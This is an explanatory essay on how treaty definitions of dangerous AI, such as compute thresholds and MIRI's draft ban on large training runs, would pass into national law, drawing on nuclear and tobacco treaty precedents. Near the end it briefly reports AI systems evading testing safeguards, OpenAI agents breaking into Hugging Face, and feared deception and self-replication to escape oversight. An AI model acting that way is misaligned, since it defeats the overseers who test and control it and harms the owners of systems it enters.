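# Defining dangerous AI in international agreements and carrying the definition into national law

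## How a treaty definition becomes national law

Campaigners, researchers and some legislators have proposed international agreements that would restrict the training (building from large amounts of data) or deployment of the most capable AI systems. Such an agreement has to define which activities are dangerous, since hardly anyone wants to ban spam filters or translation software. Each state that joins must then give the definition force in its own legal system, where companies, prosecutors and judges will read it.

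As of October 2026, no treaty in force appears to contain a binding definition of dangerous AI training. There are proposals, voluntary commitments by governments and companies, and national and regional laws whose definitions differ. But states have for decades written definitions from treaties on weapons, chemicals and public health into their own statutes, and that experience is probably the best guide to where a definition changes between treaty and statute.

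### What a definition does

A treaty definition sets what the parties ban or supervise, who owes the duty, and what inspectors look for. These parts can be poorly matched, as they are in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the United States, China and several other states have still not ratified. Under Article I, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Testing* (2026), each State Party undertakes not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and to prevent such explosions at any place under its jurisdiction or control. Because the duty falls only on states, a private company that set off a nuclear device would not itself breach the treaty, though its government might well have done so by failing to stop it.

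The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". According to a 2020 commentary from the European Leadership Network, a defence policy think tank, the negotiators left the term undefined deliberately. They believed they shared an understanding of it, and they accepted that some activities would stay lawful, including experiments on small amounts of fissile material that start no self-sustaining chain reaction. The American and Russian negotiators of the START treaties, by contrast, wrote many careful definitions. By 2020 the US government was accusing Russia of experiments that breached an American "zero-yield" standard. The commentary describes the accusation as curious, because no agreed document records which experiments each country's voluntary testing moratorium rules out.

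The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, had already rejected the idea that states read the test ban differently in a 2019 paper, citing a State Department account that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had publicly affirmed that the ban covers every test explosion, however small. This answers the question of meaning well but doesn't help much with inspection. Parties can agree entirely on what is banned and still have no shared way to find out whether someone has done it, because the ban covers explosions too small for the monitoring network to identify. The network can identify explosions of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that American officials alleged in February 2026 that China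 had carried out a test on 22 June 2020, with a magnitude of about 2.75. The network recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart, but both were far below the 500-tonne level.

Drafters of AI rules have five main ways to say which systems are dangerous:

- By training compute, where the rule applies to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations (a compute threshold).
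- By tested capability, where the rule applies once a model reaches a set level of ability in tests, such as real help with making a biological weapon (a capability threshold).
- By harm caused, where the rule applies to systems that have led, or could foreseeably lead, to damage of a stated kind and size.
- By purpose, where the rule applies to AI that someone builds or uses for a stated end, such as reaching artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks.
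- By size of the developer, where the rule applies only to companies above a set revenue or level of spending.

Laws use compute and company size as proxies for danger because they are easy to measure. People disagree about how well compute tracks danger, but a regulator can estimate compute before a model exists. A model's abilities can be tested only after some version of it has been trained, and a definition that depends on actual harm applies too late to prevent it. Arms control has long used a purpose test. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Laws can also combine these methods, for instance by placing duties only on large companies that train models above a compute threshold.

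### The routes into national law

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (Trans-Lex) sets the general rules. Article 26 binds the parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify a failure to perform. Under Article 31, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also take into account later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what the terms mean.

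The Vienna Convention doesn't specify how a treaty's definition should become binding on companies, so this depends on each state's constitution. If a parliament defines AI training more narrowly than the treaty does, a company can train a model that the treaty covers but the statute doesn't. The company then breaks no national law, but its state is in breach towards the other parties and can't use the statute as a defence.

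In the Netherlands some treaty provisions have direct effect, so courts apply them without waiting for a statute. Under Article 94 of the constitution, national rules do not apply where they conflict with treaty provisions "whose scope encompasses everyone", in the translation in ITCILO's *Constitution of the Netherlands*. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012) instead refers to provisions that may bind all persons "by virtue of their contents". The constitutional scholars Besselink and Claes trace the arrangement to 1953, when the Dutch were preparing for European integration, and note that treaties take precedence even over the constitution.

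Dutch courts can apply a treaty obligation over a conflicting national statute if the obligation is precise enough, as a dispute about smoking in cafés showed. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires states to protect people from smoke in indoor public places. The Netherlands banned smoking in bars and restaurants from July 2008, but three years later it exempted cafés with less than 70 square metres of floor and no staff. The campaign group Clean Air Nederland sued. In the judgment excerpted in Tobacco Control Laws' *Dutch Association of CAN v. Netherlands*, the Dutch Supreme Court found the treaty obligation precise enough to override the exemption. In *Verduidelijking van de rookverboden in de Tabakswet*, the responsible junior minister, van Rijn (2014), told the senate that the exemption had lost all legal effect on the day of the ruling, 10 October 2014, although parliament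 had not yet finished changing the statute. The treaty's wording was fairly loose, so a numerical limit on AI training would be easier for a Dutch judge to apply, if the judge read it as addressed to everyone and not only to governments.

In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a treaty that the government ratifies creates no offence for a British person or company until Parliament passes implementing legislation, a national statute that gives the treaty effect. For the test ban, Parliament passed the *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998*. The treaty binds each State Party, while section 1 of the Act makes it an offence for "any person" to knowingly cause a nuclear explosion, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. The Act also gives foreign inspectors rights of entry and makes it an offence to obstruct them. Britain has ratified the treaty, but no minister has brought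 the section 1 offence into force, and the official online text of the section, headed *Nuclear explosions*, is labelled "Prospective". Until the 1998 Act takes effect, causing a nuclear explosion is an offence under Part 6 of a 2001 anti-terrorism statute, headed *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2006) in the 2006 version. Unlike the 1998 Act, Part 6 allows a minister to authorise acts that would otherwise be criminal.

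American law contains both routes, and the courts decide which one applies to a given treaty. A self-executing treaty becomes federal law on ratification. Any other treaty binds the United States towards the other parties, but domestic courts cannot enforce it until Congress legislates. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States violated a convention on consular relations by failing to tell 51 named Mexican nationals of their right to contact their consulate, and that all of them were entitled to have their convictions reviewed. José Ernesto Medellín, whom a Texas court had sentenced to death for murder, was one of the 51. President George W. Bush directed state courts, by memorandum, to carry out the ruling. The Texas courts refused, and the Supreme Court upheld their refusal.

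Much of the reasoning concerned the wording of Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, read this as a promise that governments would act later through their political branches. He noted that the article does not say "shall" or "must". As further support, he cited the Charter's only remedy for non-compliance, referral to the Security Council, where the United States holds a veto. He added that nobody had identified any country whose courts treat such judgments as binding. Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, dissented and would have enforced the judgment directly.

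The test ban treaty also uses the word "undertakes", and an AI treaty might too. If states "undertake to prohibit" training above some limit, then on the majority's reasoning an American company would probably face no new legal duty until Congress passed a statute. The Court held that Congress, not the president, must turn such a treaty into domestic law, and that a president may not rely on the treaty to displace contrary state law. A later federal statute overrides an inconsistent treaty inside the United States, though the international obligation continues. The United States could also use an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, as Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress.

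The European Union has a comparable distinction within its own legislation, between regulations and directives. A regulation applies in every member state without a national statute. A directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the form and methods, so each parliament must write the content into national law, which EU lawyers call transposition. A definition in a directive can therefore end up as 27 national texts. The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so its definitions remain a single legal text for all 27 members, though some national authorities may enforce them more strictly than others.

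### Four ways to import a definition

Where a statute is necessary, its drafters can copy the treaty's words. Section 1 of the British Act repeats the phrase about any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion. Copying makes a mismatch in wording unlikely, but it also carries over whatever the treaty left vague. Neither the treaty nor the Act defines an explosion, so a British court would have to decide how small a release of nuclear energy counts.

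A statute can instead refer to an outside text as it stood on one date. The British Act's inspection rules refer to the treaty "adopted in New York on 10th September 1996". This wording is short and certain, but it becomes outdated as soon as the parties amend the treaty.

An updating reference keeps national law current by adopting an outside list or standard, including any later amendments. When the international body changes its list, national law changes too, without a new vote in parliament. The objection is that parliament has accepted rules that it has not seen and its members did not write. Access to the rules can also be a problem. Besselink and Claes mention Dutch litigation over whether an international technical standard can bind individuals if they must pay to read it. The same question could arise for any AI law that relied on technical standards, since standards bodies commonly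 sell theirs.

The remaining method is delegation, in which the legislature leaves the definition, or the power to revise it, to a minister or an agency. Section 13 of the British Act lets the Secretary of State alter the Act by order to follow an amendment of the treaty. An order that only gives effect to changes made under the treaty's simplified procedure, which covers administrative and technical matters, stands unless either House of Parliament annuls it. Any other order needs the approval of both Houses beforehand. Delegation can be fast, but it depends on the minister or agency choosing to use the power. A company planning a training run of several months also may not know which rule will apply when the run ends.

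### Four kinds of drift

Drift is a change in what a definition covers. It can happen when the definition's wording, scope or exemptions change from one text to another, when people interpret it, or as it ages.

National drafters sometimes depart from a treaty's wording because the treaty gives them nothing to copy. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, for example, does not define a nuclear weapon. Ireland's *Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act 2019*, which carries out the treaty, supplies its own definition, covering any explosive device that can release nuclear energy and was designed for "a hostile purpose" or for wartime use. A hostile purpose includes causing, or being likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage to property or the environment. The British anti-terrorism statute, by contrast, expressly includes nuclear explosive devices that are not intended as weapons.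 A nuclear device for digging a canal would therefore automatically fall under the British definition, but under the Irish one a lawyer would have to argue about the likely damage.

Drift in scope and exemptions changes which people, places or situations a definition reaches without changing its central words. Some of this is unavoidable. Britain had to turn a duty on states into an offence for persons, or there would have been nobody to prosecute. Other changes narrow the rule. Section 1 of the 1998 Act does not apply to a nuclear weapon explosion in the course of an armed conflict, and a minister, not the court, decides any dispute over whether there was an armed conflict. Article I of the treaty contains no such exception. If the test ban was never about wartime use, the exemption only spells out what the negotiators meant. The Act's treatment of the Crown (in effect, the British state)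 is harder to explain this way. The Crown can't be criminally liable under the Act, although it is the only body in Britain that owns nuclear weapons. A court may still declare its conduct unlawful, and individual public servants remain liable. The Dutch café exemption was also drift in scope, and a court reversed it.

Courts can change their interpretation of a treaty even when its text stays the same. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court gave the tobacco provision direct effect, but the University of Groningen's *The Hague Court ruling of 14-09-2016* records that a court in The Hague held in September 2016 that the same paragraph lacked it. A government letter to the lower house, in the Tweede Kamer's *Tabaksbeleid* (2019), reports that the Supreme Court ruled on 27 September 2019 that separate smoking rooms in bars and restaurants also breached the treaty, which made them illegal at once. Within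 five years, Dutch courts had read the same provision as binding, then as not binding, then as binding again with a wider reach. Many national courts would interpret an AI treaty, and most would have no shared supreme court to settle their disagreements.

Definitions can also drift over time in two ways. The parties may amend the treaty while a statute still points to the old text, or the technology may change while every text stays the same. A compute threshold is exposed to the second kind of drift because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of training compute.

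### Counting FLOP

How people count determines whether a plain number avoids the other three kinds of drift. The arithmetic can be done by hand.

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that computer chips perform on numbers with a fractional part. In AI rules, it means the total number of these operations used to train a model. Chipmakers advertise the speed of their products in operations per second, and the two measures are easy to confuse in print.

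For most large language models a standard estimate of training compute is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

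Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

If 16,000 chips each sustained 400 trillion operations per second, the run would take about 65 days. A legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover this example model, but the developer could nearly triple the training compute before reaching a threshold of 10^26.

The estimate assumes that the model uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below the lower threshold. The formula also leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and the computation other models used to generate training data. A law has to specify whether any of this counts. If the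 treaty doesn't specify this and two national regulators choose differently, the same model can exceed the threshold in one country but not in the other.

A second company might obtain the example model and train it further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 6 percent of the original compute. By the same formula, that is about 830 billion tokens. Training after the first large run is called post-training, and developers use it to add skills or change how a model behaves. If the law adds the two runs together, the total is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and under a 10^25 threshold the second company may owe every duty that the first one did. If the law counts only the compute each company used itself, the second company is at a fifth of the threshold and owes nothing, even if its training made the model dangerous.

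## Draft treaties that would ban large training runs

The most detailed treaty text on dangerous AI training probably comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group whose staff believe that superintelligence built with current methods would most likely kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen proposed articles, with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The drafters call their numbers best guesses and accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

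### Superintelligence defined by what it could do

Article II defines artificial superintelligence as any AI so far above human performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No laboratory can test for that, because a full test would be catastrophic if the model passed, and a model that fails a limited version may only have been prompted badly. A company therefore could not check in advance whether its next model met the definition, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it had.

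The same article avoids this problem by requiring the parties to assume that a developer aims to create superintelligence if it trains above the agreement's limits without authorisation from the agreement's technical body. The draft contains no procedure for rebutting this assumption, so a company that exceeded the limit while building translation software would be treated the same as one trying to create superintelligence.

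The presumption matters most under Article XII, which allows "Protective Actions" against activities that are aimed at superintelligence and violate the agreement's main rules. These include sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Because an oversized training run is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, a state with credible evidence of one already has most of what Article XII requires. Its response would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and the agreement's governing council would review it.

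The drafters would have preferred to limit capability directly, but they chose compute because developers can estimate it before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* warns that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it has been trained. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had used the same proxy in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought states might ideally require a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), but they judged the field's understanding of AI safety too undeveloped to base a verification plan on safety cases.

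The outcome definition is still useful because Article I bans superintelligence "by any means", which covers a project that builds it with little compute. The definition also gives the technical body a danger to consider when it adjusts the numerical limits.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a precedent for setting a limit with a number. It capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite it because a number avoids disputes over wording, such as the one over "nuclear explosion", a term the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty doesn't define.

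### The four limits

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a run of that size would cost about a million dollars. The drafters expect models below that level to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted a margin for later improvements. Companies already use well over this amount. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, a later plain-language version of the draft with the same limits, cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and MIRI calls the limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP won't be enough with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is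 to brake.

For models that already exist, the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them, so a ban on using them would fail. States can still try to stop people from making major changes to them. Article II treats all training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, so a developer can't avoid the lower limit by calling the work something else.

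A developer needs permission for a training run above 10^22 FLOP. Its government must report the run in advance and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. The drafters chose 10^22 because models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless and because hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident. Supervising runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also show the technical body whether models were becoming more capable for the same compute.

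The draft also limits hardware, using the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, as its unit. Any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that many, but MIRI compares the amount to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The drafters say the limit might have to fall to eight, although sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. A site with 10,000 chips is probably easy to locate.

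The hardware limit works only if 16 chips are too slow to do much harm. According to the drafters, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. Article II rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, so the claim is easy to check:

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.582 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.582 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

This assumes that every chip runs at full speed around the clock. At half speed, which is more realistic, the run takes two weeks. The drafters also assume half speed, but they get 7.3 days because they assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, a less precise format in which an H100 works about twice as fast. On their assumptions, the same 16 chips would reach the other limits as follows.

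| FLOP | Rule above this level | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 | No post-training | 73 days |
| 10^24 | No training at all | 2 years |

The drafters' commentary discusses the week and the two years but not the 73 days in which someone with 16 undeclared chips could pass the post-training limit, at least with a model small enough to train in the chips' memory. Scher and Thiergart had warned that distributed training might also let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. The 2025 draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections or work together on a job, and it caps their total memory as well as their speed.

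Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the draft also needs a rule about number formats. Article II counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers counts as 10^24, even though by length it equals half as many 16-bit operations, so developers gain no extra allowance by switching to a shorter format.

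The draft leaves other questions about counting compute open. Large trial runs count if they adjust a model's parameters, but the compute that another model uses to generate training data apparently doesn't. The draft also doesn't specify whether to add successive runs together. A developer could post-train an old model several times with 9 × 10^22 FLOP and stay under the limit each time. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but a series of runs just under 10^22 FLOP would need no approval unless the technical body treated the series as one run.

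The example model from the previous section, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is 36 times over the limit, so nobody could lawfully train it once the agreement took effect. The sparse version, at 3.6 × 10^24, would be illegal too. If the model already existed, people could go on using it. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up 800 gigabytes, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it could even run on undeclared chips. The second company's post-training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is 20 times over the post-training limit, so it would be illegal whether or not a regulator adds the original compute. The company could lawfully train on at most about 42 billion tokens instead of 830 billion, and would need approval for anything above about 4 billion.

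### Exceptions, approved techniques and restricted research

The technical body can authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its Director-General considers safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto. A carve-out may permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. The carve-outs add a purpose test to a definition based on compute, but a good purpose alone does not exempt a run. For example, training a cancer-diagnosis model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal until the technical body authorised it.

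Developers who train above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. MIRI expects the list to contain methods that existed before the agreement, so any newer method in the code would be a sign of forbidden research. The restriction covers methods ranging from model architecture to data selection, but not prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

Because better algorithms would erode the compute limits, Article VIII restricts research as well. It covers:

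- training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- training spread across sites outside monitored facilities, or designed to evade the FLOP limits
- better ways of making AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A division of the technical body classes each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. States monitor controlled activities and share the results. They must not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance AI's general abilities.

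Words like "significantly" and "dramatically" bring back the vagueness that a FLOP limit avoids. Suppose a university team finds a faster way to train models that predict protein shapes. Article VIII encourages such work, but the method might also speed up the training of language models, and nobody can be sure until someone tries. The draft leaves these cases to the Research Controls division, which answers researchers' questions and can redraw the categories. A doctoral student considering such a topic would have to ask the division whether it is allowed.

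### Who can change the definition

The Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Either country can also veto the technical body's ordinary decisions. The definition is therefore much easier to tighten for a month than to change permanently. A two-month training run could become illegal partway through and legal again before it was due to finish.

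*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the draft that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, sets the same FLOP limits in nearly the same words but puts a council of 15 members in charge, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most decisions take a majority, and carve-outs take two thirds. A proposed training run can go ahead if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time within thirty days. The November 2025 version moves control from fifteen governments to two, the United States and China. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, and France would initially have no seat on the council.

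The council can also amend the agreement itself. Other parties may send recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. A parliament that adopted the agreement through an updating reference would therefore accept in advance any amendment the United States and China later agreed on.

### What a national statute would have to add

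Each party agrees to ban any training within its jurisdiction that exceeds the limits. A legislature would have to make this an offence and decide whether the company, its directors or the engineer who started the run is liable. It would also need a rule for developers who honestly underestimated their FLOP. The draft expressly requires penalties only for restricted research, in Article IX. Under that article, each party must create or empower an agency to enforce the research rules and pass any necessary laws.

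The presumption about superintelligence would be awkward to copy into national law. If a statute made aiming at superintelligence a separate, more serious crime, courts in many countries would probably object to convicting people without proof of that aim. A legislature could avoid this problem by making the oversized training run itself a crime.

The statute would also have to make it illegal to train without written approval from foreign inspectors. Owners of large clusters would have to register them and bring them into declared facilities within 120 days. Confidentiality agreements could no longer stop staff from reporting violations. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might take private chips for public use and pay compensation, and they cite the US chemical weapons statute as a precedent for binding private industry.

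A statute that stated "10^24 FLOP" could be out of date as soon as the Director-General changed the limit. Legislatures would need to refer to the treaty limit as amended, or delegate the power to update the statutory limit quickly. An order that needed the approval of both Houses of Parliament, as some do under the British nuclear test statute, might well take longer to pass than the thirty days an emergency change lasts.

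American courts would look closely at the treaty's verbs. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, each party "shall not develop" superintelligence, while the November text uses "does not develop". The absence of "shall" counted against enforcement in *Medellín*, so the change may weaken any argument that the agreement binds American companies without a statute. Even with a statute, the research rules would raise a constitutional question about free speech. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information about nuclear weapons by default, including information that private people produce. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb.

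### Other drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit called the Moratorium Threshold. Developers whose training runs fall between 10^21 FLOP, the Danger Threshold, and that limit would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. Sixteen H100 GPUs would reach 10^21 FLOP in less than 18 hours, so these requirements would apply to many university researchers.

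The 2023 draft bans possessing and using models above the ceiling, as well as developing them. It would be illegal to own the existing copy of the example model, which MIRI would let people keep. Even a small post-training run on that model would be illegal, because the model is already above the ceiling.

The two drafts also define an operation differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, although developers now usually train with shorter ones. Read literally, this definition would exclude 16-bit operations. A regulator could instead count each 16-bit operation as half a 32-bit one, which would reduce the example model's count to 1.8 × 10^25, still above the ceiling.

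The 2023 text separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence, which it defines by performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks. It contains no presumption about when a model has reached that level, so a government could deny that a particular model had done so, and there would be no agreed test to settle it. Its main duties use the phrase "undertakes to prohibit", the kind of wording at issue in *Medellín*. Parties would review the ceiling at least once a year in Geneva, and states could apply stricter rules based on other criteria, such as a model's performance in tests.

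A treaty can also use compute only to decide which models to examine. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty under which auditors would examine models above a compute threshold, as well as the developer's security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. In this design the auditors decide what is dangerous. National law would have to give each institute the power to halt a private company's work and set a standard of unacceptable risk that a court could review.

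Tests of AI models are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues cite a statement by the UK's institute that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that their systems are safe.

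Proposals also differ on where oversight should start. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP in their review. The example model exceeds all of them. The second company's post-training run, counted alone, exceeds all but the highest.

Drafters have paid less attention to when the limits should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers this question for a compute limit like MIRI's in an agreement between China and the members of NATO. The paper distinguishes conditions for raising the limit from conditions for ending the agreement. Finke surveyed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. A condition for AI would need to track the real danger, even though companies would have strong financial reasons to meet it without reducing that danger. A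 council of experts could judge whether the condition had been met, but governments might weigh mass unemployment against extinction differently than the experts would.

Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at its start would specify the conditions for safe development. Signatories would therefore join without knowing what would count as safe. They could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built large AI data centre so far took to construct. The notice is short because signatories may need to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Under MIRI's draft, a departing state must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves.

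### Objections

MIRI's draft defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues call this definition "possibly too broad" and accept that further work should exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad because a definition limited to today's machine learning might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence with other techniques. This seems a reasonable trade-off for the training rules, which leave small runs unrestricted however broadly AI is defined. The research rules have no minimum compute threshold, so the broad definition could affect people who have never trained a large model.

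The treaty's drafters concede that restrictions on research are "normally a bad idea", but argue that AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one leaves the other free to advance. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, though they acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on an alternative kind of AI unnoticed. This is a fair case for having a restriction, but it does little to help those drafting national law, who must word the restriction precisely enough for a criminal court.

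Limiting training would also mean losing some of AI's benefits. MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", and Finke assumes that unrestricted AI development would bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. The drafters say people could keep using existing models and apply for carve-outs, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify losing those benefits. As evidence of concern, they cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which a minority of 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. A government that thought the risk was nearer 1 percent might still want some limit on training, but would probably choose one well above 10^24.

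## What governments have agreed so far, and what they left undefined

No government has adopted any of these drafts, but since 2023 governments have signed a series of voluntary declarations on advanced AI. None of these declarations contains a number or a test that a company could use to determine whether its next model counts as dangerous.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. They saw particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, which they described as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included narrower systems with harmful abilities in this category. Each country remained free to write its own rules.

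The word "today's" can be read in two ways. If it refers to November 2023, the benchmark is roughly OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), and many later models are well past it. If it refers to whatever date the phrase is applied, only the few leading models count, and a model leaves the category when its rivals overtake it, although it is no less dangerous than before. The declaration created no legal duties, so nobody had to choose between these readings, but a judge would have to if a statute copied the phrase.

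In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies kept most of the Bletchley wording but left out narrow AI and the word "today's". The comparison is now with "the most advanced models", which probably means a standard that moves as models improve. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

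This is a stronger promise than any government made at the summits, but each company sets the threshold on which its promise depends. The commitments call for input from trusted outsiders, including home governments "as appropriate", but give none of them a veto. A company may base its thresholds on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. Two signatories could therefore get identical test results for the 400-billion-parameter example model and reach opposite decisions without breaking the commitments. A company close to its threshold could also raise it. The capability thresholds that companies have since published differ.

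Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, signed a separate statement in Seoul the next day. They went further than Bletchley by naming abilities that could create severe risks, such as helping non-state actors "meaningfully" to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight through deception or unauthorised self-replication. They planned to work on thresholds with companies and researchers and to present proposals at the next summit in France. A usable threshold would have to replace "meaningfully" with something a tester can measure. For example, a model might save an experienced chemist a week of reading without getting a beginner any closer to a weapon, and the statement does not settle whether that counts as meaningful help.

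The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement in favour of AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities, a description that could apply to any AI system, from a spam filter to a frontier model. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, along with more than eighty other countries and organisations. It dealt mainly with access to AI and its use for development, and it also set no threshold. The number of signatories grew as the definition of danger became less specific, probably because a government commits to very little by signing a text with no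 threshold.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission again used the word "frontier" in a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They pointed to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

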